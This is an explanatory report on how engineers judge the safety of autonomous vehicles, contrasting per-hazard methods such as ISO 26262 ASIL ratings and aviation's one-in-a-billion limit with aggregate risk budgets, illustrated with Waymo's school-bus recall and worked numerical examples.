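# Event-level and aggregate risk in autonomous systems that work in open environments, and the risk-subsidy problem

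## What is the difference between event-level risk and aggregate risk?

Event-level risk and aggregate risk are two ways of judging whether an autonomous system, such as a driverless car or an uncrewed ship, is safe enough to operate. An event-level judgement covers one hazardous event or scenario at a time, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. An aggregate judgement covers the total harm that engineers expect from all events over a fleet or an operating life, usually expressed per mile or per hour. The two judgements can differ for the same system. Most of the evidence on how they differ comes from automated road vehicles, which drive among the public and whose crashes companies and regulators count.

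The driverless taxis of Alphabet's Waymo are an example. By the end of June 2026 they had covered about 271 million miles with no human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. By its own estimate, the taxis had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse. That is 55 fewer, which implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

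Waymo's cars repeatedly made the same mistake around school buses. Waymo described the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would in some circumstances set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, reported that the Austin school district had counted about two dozen cases by January 2026. Waymo's chief safety officer said none of them was a collision.

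By then Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked, and NHTSA (2026) noted that most of the incidents it had identified came after the remedy of 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

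A comparison of crash rates leaves out those two dozen school-bus incidents in Austin because nobody was hit, so an engineer who saw only the crash total would find nothing to repair. The list of incidents, in turn, doesn't show that the fleet appears to injure far fewer people than human drivers do.

### The vocabulary of risk

Most of the terms come from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which covers harm from malfunctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) sets out the standard's definitions. *Harm* is physical injury or damage to people. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and a *hazardous event* is a hazard combined with an operational situation, meaning a scenario that can occur during the vehicle's life. A car that sets off when it should stay put is a hazard. If it does so beside a school bus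 while pupils cross the road, that is a hazardous event. Setting off at an empty junction at three in the morning is a different hazardous event, much less likely to hurt anybody.

*Risk* is the probability of harm combined with its *severity*, an estimate of how badly the event could injure one or more people. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Its companion, ISO 21448, adds hazards that arise in vehicles where nothing has broken, from a gap in the specification or the technical limits of a sensor. UL 4600, written for autonomous products, widens harm to *loss*, which also includes damage to property and the environment and the injury or death of animals.

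*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after engineers have taken precautions. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) observe in *Toward a Harmonized Approach* that careful development can reduce the inherent risk of an automated vehicle but cannot eliminate it. The road-vehicle standards therefore define safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*, where unreasonable risk is risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition sets no numerical limit and doesn't specify whether society should judge each hazard or the vehicle's total harm, so people who work at either level can claim to be applying it.

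The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to function, such as certain roads, certain speeds and rain up to a certain intensity. An *open context*, in the definition that Loba and colleagues use, is an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is too complex, too unpredictable or still changing. A system can still face an open context within its ODD. Koopman and Widen recount how a robotaxi followed a long articulated bus, tracked the front half, ignored the back half and drove into it. City streets with buses are an ordinary part of a robotaxi's domain, but a written list of conditions can easily omit the fact that some buses bend in the middle.

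### The sum that links the two levels

If severity is a number, such as the expected count of serious injuries per event, then multiplying it by probability gives a risk that engineers can add up. Aggregate risk is then the sum over all operating conditions:

**R = Σᵢ Eᵢ × λᵢ × Sᵢ**

Here Eᵢ is exposure, the share of the fleet's miles driven in condition *i*. The event rate λᵢ is the number of hazardous events per mile in that condition, and Sᵢ is the average harm per event, including events that end without injury. R is the expected harm per mile. Multiplying R by the miles the fleet will drive over its operating life gives the expected harm over that life. If several kinds of event can happen in one condition, each kind has its own term in the sum.

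The numbers below are invented. They compare human drivers with an automated fleet over the same mix of three conditions. For simplicity, an event is equally severe whoever is driving.

| Condition | Share of miles | Serious injuries per event | Events per million miles in the condition: human | Events per million miles in the condition: automated | Injuries per million fleet miles: human | Injuries per million fleet miles: automated |
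|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 90% | 0.02 | 10 | 2 | 0.180 | 0.036 |
| Rain at night | 9% | 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| Near a stopped school bus | 1% | 0.30 | 10 | 30 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| All conditions | 100% | | | | 0.300 | 0.171 |

The automated fleet causes 43 percent less harm in total than human drivers, but it is three times as dangerous as they are near school buses. The one percent of its miles driven there produces more than half of the harm it causes. The table shows both results, but its bottom row shows only the total reduction.

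A change in exposure can change the total even if the vehicle drives the same way. Suppose the fleet expands into school districts, so that stopped buses account for 3 percent of its miles and dry daylight drops to 88 percent. The automated total rises to 0.350 serious injuries per million miles, against 0.356 for human drivers on the same routes, and the fleet's advantage shrinks from 43 percent to less than 2 percent. Developers adjust exposure deliberately. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which explains how Waymo approves new software for release, describes capping a fleet's miles and dividing them among cities to keep residual risk within bounds.

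UL 4600 strongly recommends summing the risk of the whole item, but the equation is hard to fill in. Every row needs its own estimates, and in an open context some rows are missing because nobody has thought of them. Favarò and colleagues concede that risks from such diverse sources cannot yet be combined in a fully quantitative way. Waymo instead weighs twelve criteria together and reaches a qualitative judgement.

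A crash record avoids this problem because we can use it to estimate R directly, without knowing the rows. This is the main practical advantage of an aggregate measure such as positive risk balance, the requirement that an automated vehicle cause no more harm overall than comparable human driving. However, the estimate doesn't show the individual rows that make up the total.

A crash record also covers only past harm, while risk is about expected harm. Two dozen school-bus incidents without an injury do not mean that the severity term is zero. If the incidents were alike and independent, that record would still be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a chance of injury as high as 12 percent per incident.

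### Two meanings of "event-level"

Writers on vehicle safety use "event-level" for two different exercises, and much confusion follows from running them together.

An event-level approach sets a risk limit for each identified hazard. In the carmakers' practice that Koopman and Widen describe, based on ISO 26262, engineers list the hazards, analyse the risk of each and reduce it until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. They then consider the vehicle safe. They judge each class of events by its probability and severity, so a terrible event can be accepted if it is rare enough. ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the remaining risks. A thousand hazards, each limited to one serious injury per billion miles, can together cause one per million miles.

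The other exercise is to judge whether the vehicle behaved acceptably in a particular scenario. Favarò and colleagues have this in mind when they set aggregate measures of outcomes beside evidence of acceptable behaviour in single events, such as compliance with the rules of the road. Judging behaviour in this way does not require estimating a probability. For example, a car that passes a school bus whose stop arm is out has behaved unacceptably whether or not a child was near.

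A system's conduct can meet the risk limit for each hazard and still be judged unreasonable. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it calculates that the junction is clear, and suppose that a study found fewer rear-end collisions as a result. The manoeuvre might well be acceptable under a calculation of risk. They still expect the public to regard it as unreasonable, because the manufacturer has programmed the car to break a traffic law.

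Judging fault one crash at a time can also miss a pattern of risk. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a hypothetical robotaxi fleet that has twice as many rear-end crashes as human drivers do. Each time, the driver behind is blamed. Only a count across the whole fleet reveals that something in the way the robotaxis brake is getting them hit.

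Engineers can also count conduct, but they have to choose a denominator. One of Waymo's twelve criteria compares compliance with traffic rules against targets, which Waymo may state as events per mile or as success per encounter. The choice matters most for rare situations. In the invented table, the automated fleet has 30 hazardous events per million miles driven near stopped buses, but only 0.3 per million miles of all its driving, which is small enough to overlook. Waymo maintains that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. To test this, one would want the failure rate per stopped bus encountered, for both the cars and human drivers. Crash totals and violation counts don't provide that rate. Even the rate would not fully measure risk, because it omits how much harm each failure is likely to do.

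Favarò and colleagues argue that a developer needs both aggregate and event-level evidence, so the choice between them is a false one. They also reject framing the dispute as one between utilitarians, who care about total outcomes, and deontologists, who care about whether each act is right. Their argument carries some weight because it comes from Waymo, whose aggregate results are its strongest selling point. They say less about what happens when the two kinds of evidence conflict. The paper sets no numerical thresholds and does not formally rank any criterion above another, although Waymo says that single events have in the past been enough to block a release or restrict one already on the road.

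### Three ways a total can mislead

The two levels can give conflicting results because addition lets a gain in one place cancel a loss in another, whether across components, conditions or people.

One component's safety gain can offset the risk added by another within a single term of the aggregate risk sum. Automatic emergency braking may lower the rate of hazardous events while the automated driver raises it, and the measured rate is the net result. The braking system's gain then conceals the harm added by the automated driver, which Koopman and Widen call a *risk subsidy*.

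Lower risk in one condition can offset higher risk in another, as dry daylight did for the school buses in the table. Harm can also move from one group of people to another, for instance from car occupants to pedestrians, even when every row looks satisfactory, because R counts injuries without recording who suffers them. When the total falls but an identifiable group ends up worse off, this is usually called *risk transfer*.

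Concern about relying on a total alone extends well beyond Koopman and Widen. Specialists from industry, universities and public agencies discussed it at a 2024 Dagstuhl seminar, though Koopman helped to organise the event. The seminar report, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), says a purely statistical average is likely to be insufficient. It asks developers to consider at least risk transfer, negligent driving and specific hazards found before or after deployment.

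Koopman and Widen use "risk subsidy" only for the offset between components. In this report, "the risk-subsidy problem" covers all three offsets, because in each one a real improvement makes up for a deterioration that the total doesn't show.

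## How do engineers judge risk event by event, and what does that assume?

Carmakers judge hazardous events one by one using hazard analysis and risk assessment, a procedure in ISO 26262. Engineers first list the ways an *item* (the system they are developing, such as the brakes) could malfunction. They brainstorm, work through the possible failures of each part, and consult field studies and records of past defects, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). They then imagine each malfunction in different driving situations. A combination that could hurt someone is a hazardous event, which they rate on three scales.

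*Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries). *Exposure* runs from E0, for situations that almost never arise, to E4, for very frequent ones. It describes how often a situation such as motorway driving occurs, not how often a fault such as brake failure does. *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and reflects whether an average driver, fit to drive and with ordinary training, could avoid the harm. C3 is for failures that such a driver would find hard or impossible to control.

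If no rating is zero, the sum of the three numbers determines the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL). A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, a carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough.

The engineers then write a *safety goal*, a requirement for the whole vehicle that inherits the ASIL of the hazardous event, and translate it into requirements for hardware and software. An NHTSA study of a single item, the accelerator control in electric vehicles, produced seven safety goals and 202 safety requirements.

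### Unintended braking on a motorway

Suppose a fault in the controller makes a car brake hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. The ratings here are illustrative. A lorry that hits a car at motorway speed could kill the car's occupants, so severity is S3. Motorway driving with traffic close behind is common, so exposure is E4. The driver can override the brakes by pressing the accelerator, but some drivers would react too late, so controllability is C2. The three ratings add up to 9, which gives ASIL C.

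The same fault on a town street is a separate hazardous event with its own ratings, and both events change if nobody is driving.

| Situation in which the car brakes without cause | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, lorry close behind, driver can override | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | C |
| Motorway, lorry close behind, no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
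| Town street at 30 km/h, car close behind, driver can override | S1 | E4 | C2 | 7 | A |
| Town street at 30 km/h, car close behind, no driver | S1 | E4 | C3 | 8 | B |

One safety goal, that the car must not brake hard without cause, can cover both the motorway and the town street. Its level is the higher of the two, which is C with a driver and D without one.

An ASIL determines how rigorously the carmaker must design and test. For random hardware faults, it also sets numerical limits, which engineers check by calculation. It sets no such limits for software, because there is no widely accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025), their account of how BMW developed a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams, Werling, Faller and colleagues explain that engineers instead rely on development methods that have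 worked in earlier projects. An engineer can therefore complete the hazard analysis without calculating how likely the braking fault is.

### When nobody is at the wheel

Removing the driver raises the motorway event from ASIL C to ASIL D, although the brakes, the road and the lorry are the same. Engineers may also count the lorry driver's reaction, but the C3 rating assumes that the lorry driver often can't stop in time.

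Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* that the risk ratings for a conventional car already assume a competent driver. That driver is expected to press harder on the brake pedal when the power assistance fails, steer through a tyre blowout, and stop in the dark after the headlamps go out. If a company converts the car into a driverless one, the automation has to do all of this, but the company may never have seen the analysis that contains those assumptions. Koopman, Kane and Black advise it to analyse the vehicle afresh and to treat defects already reported in comparable cars as possible, such as a drivetrain that signals the opposite of the car's direction of travel.

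Drivers also compensate for small errors that would be too expensive to eliminate. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system. A driver cannot control a violent steering error even with both hands on the wheel, so the hazard calls for ASIL D, but a simple cap on steering force prevents it. That leaves gentle drifting, which the driver can correct. The carmaker might then tolerate one lapse every thousand hours, a rate low enough to be safe but high enough to confirm in road tests.

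This division of labour no longer works at Level 3, where the car drives itself under set conditions and the driver may look away but must take over on request. The sensors and software have to catch almost every dangerous situation without the driver's help. In another of Werling and colleagues' examples, the car ahead swerves around a vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. They assume that this happens once every 50 hours and that, if the automated car never reacted, one crash in ten would be fatal. To keep deaths from this scenario to one per billion hours, the car may miss the obstacle no more than once in two million encounters. Yet the ratings for the same event (S3, E2, C3) give only ASIL B, and an engineer could not work out the one-in-two-million limit from that classification alone.

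### Splitting a situation into smaller ones

The exposure rating depends on how broadly the analyst defines a situation. In the standard's guidance tables, E4 covers situations that take up more than 10 percent of operating time, E3 those between 1 and 10 percent, and E2 those below 1 percent. Suppose cars spend 12 percent of their time on motorways with traffic close behind. If the analyst treats this as one situation, it is rated E4, and unintended braking with a driver present is rated ASIL C.

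Now suppose the analyst divides it by daylight and darkness and by wet and dry road, into four situations of 3 percent each. Each one is E3, and the event drops to ASIL B. Dividing each of those into four again, by lane and by gradient, yields sixteen situations of 0.75 percent. Each is E2, and the event drops to ASIL A. If the event rate λ and the harm per event S are the same throughout, the total hasn't moved:

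**12% × λ × S = 4 × 3% × λ × S = 16 × 0.75% × λ × S**

The real risk may even rise, because a lower level permits less rigorous development, which can make the fault more frequent.

ISO 26262 cautions against choosing a level of detail that lowers the ASIL inappropriately, but people have to judge what is appropriate. Narrowing a situation can be sound. Werling and colleagues point out that the controllability rating may reflect only the reactions of drivers and other road users. If something else often prevents the crash, such as a long gap behind the car, engineers can write the short gap into the definition of the situation, which may lower its exposure. This is reasonable because the cases they leave out are harmless. That reason does not apply to the sixteen-way split, which leaves no cases out. It would be sensible to split a situation only where severity or controllability differs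 between the parts, and to rate the parts together otherwise.

Two criticisms of the standards make this problem harder to dismiss. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) finds the term "operational situation" vague when applied to automated driving, so analysts have no firm definition for deciding where one situation ends and the next begins. Koopman and Widen argue that companies mainly interested in compliance have a strong incentive to read a standard's definitions in the way that costs them least.

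### Nobody has to add up the hazards

Adding up the risk from all hazardous events would expose an artificial split of one event into several, because the risks of the parts would add up to the risk of the whole. But ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require this sum and provides no limit to compare it with. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that the standard sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk and manages risk implicitly, through the ratings.

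An example from Werling and colleagues shows how much risk the ratings can leave out. A tree falls onto a German motorway between an automated car and the vehicle ahead. They estimate that this happens about six times per billion hours of driving and that, if the car does nothing, the chance of severe injury is one in ten, which gives 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours. Such falls are so rare that their exposure rating is E0, for which ISO 26262 doesn't require a classification. Accepting that one risk seems reasonable, but 250 unrelated hazards, each as rare and as dangerous as the tree, would together cause 150 severe injuries per billion hours, and none would receive an ASIL. That equals the rate of severe or fatal injuries caused by human drivers in the paper's invented accident statistics. BMW's framework guards against this by adding the risk from all scenarios and comparing the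 sum with a limit for the vehicle.

Without such a limit, the people doing the analysis largely decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Johnsen, Dodig Crnkovic and colleagues object to this in *Risk-based Decision-making Fallacies*. They argue that standards requiring the absence of unreasonable risk should also guard against unreasonable judgements, since even experts misjudge rare dangers. They want companies to record each residual risk, justify it and plan how to keep reducing it. This would make the accepted risks visible, but someone would still have to add them up to get a total.

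### Hazards when nothing has broken

In the motorway example a controller failed, but a car could brake just as hard with every part working if its radar mistook a metal bridge for an obstacle. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended design is safe. Werling and colleagues use potholes to illustrate what this assumption misses. If nobody has written a requirement for the car to slow down on bad surfaces, then driving into a pothole at full speed isn't a malfunction, and the hazard analysis won't lead to a requirement about potholes.

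ISO 21448 covers these cases. It uses the term *functional insufficiency* for the underlying weakness, such as a radar's inability to distinguish a bridge from a stationary car. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour, such as a low bridge just beyond the crest of a hill. Engineers search for such conditions through analysis and testing, improve the design and search again. They aim to shrink the set of scenarios that are both hazardous and unknown until the remaining risk is reasonable.

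*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) adds system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to the ISO 26262 process. Engineers use STPA to look for unsafe control actions in the system as a whole, including ones that occur when no component has failed.

Werling and colleagues still find gaps in both standards. ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they find, but no perception system will detect every pedestrian within 50 metres to an accuracy of one metre. However much developers improve the system, some combination of light, clothing and weather will make it fail. ISO 21448 allows for imperfect perception and, for Level 3 and above, suggests dividing a numerical risk limit for the vehicle into targets for its components. Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how to do this. They also see little point in separating the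 two standards' analyses, and BMW's hazard analysis starts with what the car might do wrong, whatever the cause.

Koopman and Widen raise a different objection, that ISO 21448 provides for learning after release but presumes developers can make the specification complete enough to remove unreasonable risk before the first car is sold.

### Where aviation's one-in-a-billion limit comes from

Aviation regulators also limit the risk of each event, but they derived their limit from an overall accident rate. British regulators began developing it for Concorde in the 1960s. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, recounts the reasoning. The regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems. They concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe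 accident in ten million flight hours.

To check a design against that total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the results, which the regulators considered impractical. They assumed instead that no more than 100 failure conditions in an aircraft's systems could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share:

**(10⁻⁶ × 10%) ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour**

*System Design and Analysis*, the European Joint Aviation Authorities' counterpart to the American guidance, calls the assumption of 100 failure conditions arbitrary. The number matters because the total risk grows with each condition added. In a fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in all, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would be expected to cause 0.09 accidents, so it would probably never happen. A hundred such conditions would be expected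 to cause nine accidents. If there were really 1,000, systems alone would cause one accident per million hours, as many as the regulators originally attributed to all causes.

Regulators have always combined the numerical limit with other rules. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable it is, and separate limits apply to failures that can stay hidden. The FAA also warns that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can occur, and that the figure is not a goal for the accident rate. The FAA has kept the values because airliners designed under the combined rules have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the rules as a whole, but it can't show how much the one-in-a-billion limit contributed.

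The JAA excluded software from the calculation, reasoning that nobody can tell how many errors, or what kinds, remain in a finished program. Software largely controls how an automated car drives, so excluding it would leave out much of what an engineer would want to calculate.

### What the method takes for granted

Judging risk event by event lets engineers start before a vehicle exists, give each team a definite requirement, and correct a dangerous design before it injures anybody. But the ratings describe the vehicle's overall safety only if several assumptions hold, and driverless operation makes all of them less likely to hold.

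One assumption is that somebody keeps the system within its limits. Aircraft designers can leave part of this task to the pilot, who is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen point out that a driverless car has to detect for itself that it has left its operational design domain, for instance when a downpour arrives on a day with a sunny forecast. Detecting this may be harder than stopping safely. A car whose training data contained too few people in yellow clothing might fail to recognise a construction worker as a person, and would then not detect that anything was wrong. The traffic-jam system in Werling and colleagues' example still has a driver. It hands back control in rain or before roadworks, and stops in its lane if the driver doesn't respond.

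Exposure ratings also assume a known and fairly stable environment. Engineers can take many of them from standard tables, such as those from the German carmakers' association. But a robotaxi working through the night in a city centre may meet a very different mix of situations from a privately owned car, and Koopman, Kane and Black warn that both exposure and severity may need new ratings. In aviation, where the FAA has no accepted figure for an environmental condition, an applicant must either justify a probability or assume that the condition is always present.

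Engineers can add the expected harms from different hazards whether or not the hazards are independent, as long as they don't count the same injury twice. Independence matters when they multiply small probabilities to get tiny ones. If each of two braking channels has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, and the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both channels, both will fail about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. The FAA therefore calls for specific studies of shared causes, such as a fire, a burst tyre or a common design error.

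Hazards can also be linked through the measures meant to control them. A robotaxi that stops in its lane when its software cannot handle a situation reduces the risk of a crash, but it may block a fire engine. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require engineers to examine such links between otherwise unrelated hazards.

Everything else depends on a nearly complete list of hazardous events. An aircraft has a limited number of functions, so engineers can consider what happens if each one is lost or goes wrong. A car's hazards depend much more on what other people do around it. Werling and colleagues make the task manageable by describing only what affects the consequences of dangerous behaviour and leaving its possible causes for later. They leave rain out of the first list, for example, because it may make a late reaction more likely but doesn't change the consequences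 of the resulting collision. Even for a car that only follows other vehicles in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, they know of no method that would let engineers claim to have found every hazard. A missing hazard gets no rating or safety goal, and it isn't counted in any total that engineers calculate from the list. A large number of missing hazards could matter together, even if each is very rare and may hardly matter alone.

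## Why does an open environment make an aggregate risk target necessary?

The total risk of an autonomous system is the risk from the hazardous events that its engineers have listed plus the risk from the events they have missed:

**R = R(listed) + R(missed)**

An event-by-event analysis limits only the first term. A developer can show that each of a thousand listed events is acceptable, but the second term, R(missed), may be negligible or may exceed the combined risk of the listed events. In a fenced yard where little changes, engineers can shrink R(missed) by completing the list. They can't complete it in an open environment, so a limit must apply to the total risk to cover the missed events.

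Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each catastrophic failure condition keeps the total within the allowance of 10⁻⁷ only if there are no more than 100 conditions. Suppose an autonomous system has 10,000, each exactly at the limit:

**10,000 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁵ per hour**

Every condition meets its limit, yet the total risk is 100 times the allowance. Engineers could tighten the limit for each condition to 10⁻¹¹, but they would have to know that there are 10,000 conditions, because they get that figure by dividing the allowance equally among them.

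### Many rare hazards

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, argued that developers can avoid the problem by driving a great many test miles and fixing whatever goes wrong, but only if the risk comes from a fairly small number of hazard types. He compared two cases in which a vehicle meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles and its developer drives a billion test miles.

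| | Few types | Many types |
|---|---|---|
| Types of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between encounters with any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during testing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of types that appear during testing | practically all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises once engineers fix every type that appeared | no surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

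The two vehicles start out equally dangerous and have about the same number of incidents. With few hazard types, each one occurs about ten times, so engineers have plenty of chances to understand and remove it. With many types, nearly every incident is new, and fixing about a thousand different defects makes the vehicle only 1 percent safer. The result depends on how rare each type is compared with the distance driven, so it also holds for smaller numbers. If a vehicle meets a hazard every 100,000 miles and there are 10,000 types, fixing every hazard found in 10 million test miles still removes only about 1 percent of the risk.

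A limit on each hazard would not rule out the second vehicle. If it averages 30 miles per hour, it encounters each particular surprise once in 3.3 billion hours, which would satisfy aviation's limit even if every surprise were catastrophic, but it encounters a surprise of some kind about every 33,000 hours.

Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* when its many rare values together make up a large share of the total. Whether road hazards are distributed this way is an empirical question, and Koopman put a question mark after the phrase on his slide. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he claims only that a heavy tail could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. A real fleet probably lies between his two cases. Developers remove its common hazards early in testing, so progress looks rapid at first, then slows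 as the remaining risk comes from ever rarer events.

We should expect a long list of hazards because hazards often arise from combinations. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on an online forum, points out that the number of unusual cases grows exponentially with the number of ways in which situations can differ. Twenty features that may each be present or absent give more than a million combinations. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In the first, a pedestrian is leaning on a pole fixed in the ground, and the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross and drive on. In the second, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign. A training set could contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs and still lack the second scene.

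A good fix for one rare problem may also fix a whole family of others, because many combinations call for the same response. The forum post's claim that patching one won't fix the others is therefore too strong as a general rule. If each fix in the second column of the table also fixed nine related types, the billion test miles would remove nearly 10 percent of the risk instead of 1 percent. But Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to fix even the problem that prompted it. How heavy the tail is therefore depends partly on how well a particular system generalises, and outsiders can't judge that from the number of defects a company says it has fixed.

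### A budget for outcomes

Even if nobody can list every situation in advance, it is possible to list every kind of outcome. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) builds a method on this idea and proposes it as a replacement for the hazard analysis in ISO 26262 for self-driving vehicles.

They have two main objections to that analysis. The number of relevant situations is virtually infinite unless the operational design domain is very small, and an automated car helps to choose the situations it gets into, so exposure is not a fixed input. Suppose a fault limits braking to 4 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. This is a hazard for a human driver, who expects the brakes to do more. An automated car that knows about the fault can slow down and keep a longer gap. If its designers have also designed it to treat anything above 3 metres per second squared as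 uncomfortable, it will rarely need to brake harder than 4. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), which concerns the hazards covered by ISO 21448, raises the same difficulty with an earlier case study that estimated exposure from the journeys of experienced human drivers.

In the method of Warg and colleagues, developers first define *consequence classes*, such as light injury, serious injury and death, and set a maximum frequency for each. These maximums are the *quantitative risk norm*. Developers then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap and leave nothing out, for example by who is hit and at what speed. Each incident type gets its own maximum frequency, and keeping below it becomes a safety goal. Finally, developers check that the incident types together stay within the norm:

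**Σₖ f(j,k) < F(j) for every consequence class j**

Here f(j,k) is how often incident type *k* leads to consequence *j*, and F(j) is the budget for that consequence. The figures below are invented, and "pedestrian" includes cyclists.

| Incident type | Allowed per billion hours | Light injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian below 10 km/h | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian at 10 km/h or more | 20 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
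| Any other crash with an injury | 200 | 150 | 45 | 5 |
| Sum | | 228 | 85 | 7 |
| Budget | | 250 | 80 | 10 |

Light injuries and deaths are within budget, but serious injuries exceed it by 5. The developers could lower the limit for slow collisions with pedestrians from 100 to 80. That would reduce the total for serious injuries by 6, to 79, but it would make the first safety goal harder to meet.

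A crash that nobody foresaw still counts against one of the rows. If an odd reflection hides a cyclist and the car hits her at 8 km/h, the crash counts against the first row, just as it would if a software bug or a broken sensor had caused it. One budget for all causes removes the boundary between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It also exposes a weakness in the integrity levels. Under ISO 26262, a safety goal rated ASIL A can lead to requirements for thousands of software elements, each of which inherits ASIL A. The goal keeps the same rating even though thousands of possible faults can now violate it. If the goal were a frequency, engineers would have to divide it among the elements.

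The list is complete because it ends with "any other crash with an injury", but that category tells a designer almost nothing about what to build. Warg and colleagues recognise this and require each incident type to be useful for writing more detailed requirements. They also accept that engineers will still need to analyse scenarios to design a car that meets the goals. Engineers no longer need to know every situation the car might meet to state what safety requires, but they still need to deal with the unknown ones to show that the car achieves it.

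The paper leaves open what the budgets should be. It acknowledges that stating how many deaths and injuries per hour a vehicle may cause may be controversial, but argues that existing standards make the same allowance implicitly. It also warns that if children turned out to be harder to avoid than adults, a developer could satisfy the inequality with safety goals under which every permitted death was a child's, an outcome it considers hardly acceptable.

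Later work turns the norm into requirements that engineers can test. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) sets a minimum average time between collisions with pedestrians for each range of impact speeds. It combines this with how often the car encounters a pedestrian on a given type of road:

**Highest allowed chance of a collision per encounter = average time between encounters ÷ minimum average time between collisions**

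If the car encounters a pedestrian in its path every 10 hours and the norm allows one such collision every 10 million hours, the car may hit no more than one pedestrian in a million encounters. On a road with ten times as many encounters per hour, the chance of a collision in each encounter would have to be ten times lower.

In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, who also worked on the original proposal, de Campos and colleagues have the automated driving system assess, as it drives, whether it is meeting the norm. The assessment accounts for the system's capability, the conditions outside and the chance that other road users will avoid a crash, and the car adjusts how cautiously it drives. This suits an environment that changes from hour to hour, but the car may misjudge its capability in the situations nobody prepared it for.

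### Adding up the whole system

UL 4600 also starts from the total risk. Koopman and Widen explain that it treats a measure as acceptable if it is sufficient to achieve the overall risk that the safety case sets for the whole vehicle. A developer following it therefore has to show that a hazard is small enough given all the other risks, because showing that it is small on its own isn't sufficient. This is why the standard strongly recommends summing the risks. According to *Risk Management Core*, the standard also calls for a calculated incident probability to come with a statement of confidence that covers the entire chain of causes, so a sum of guesses should not pass even if it looks precise.

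The standard recommends summing risks but does not require it, and whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means, so a lenient developer can set a high limit on the total. Summing the known hazards shows when many small risks have added up, but it covers missed events only if the developer adds an allowance for them. In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues give each hazard they have to reduce a provisional budget, set as a fraction of the vehicle's limit. A developer using this method could leave part of the limit unassigned for hazards discovered later.

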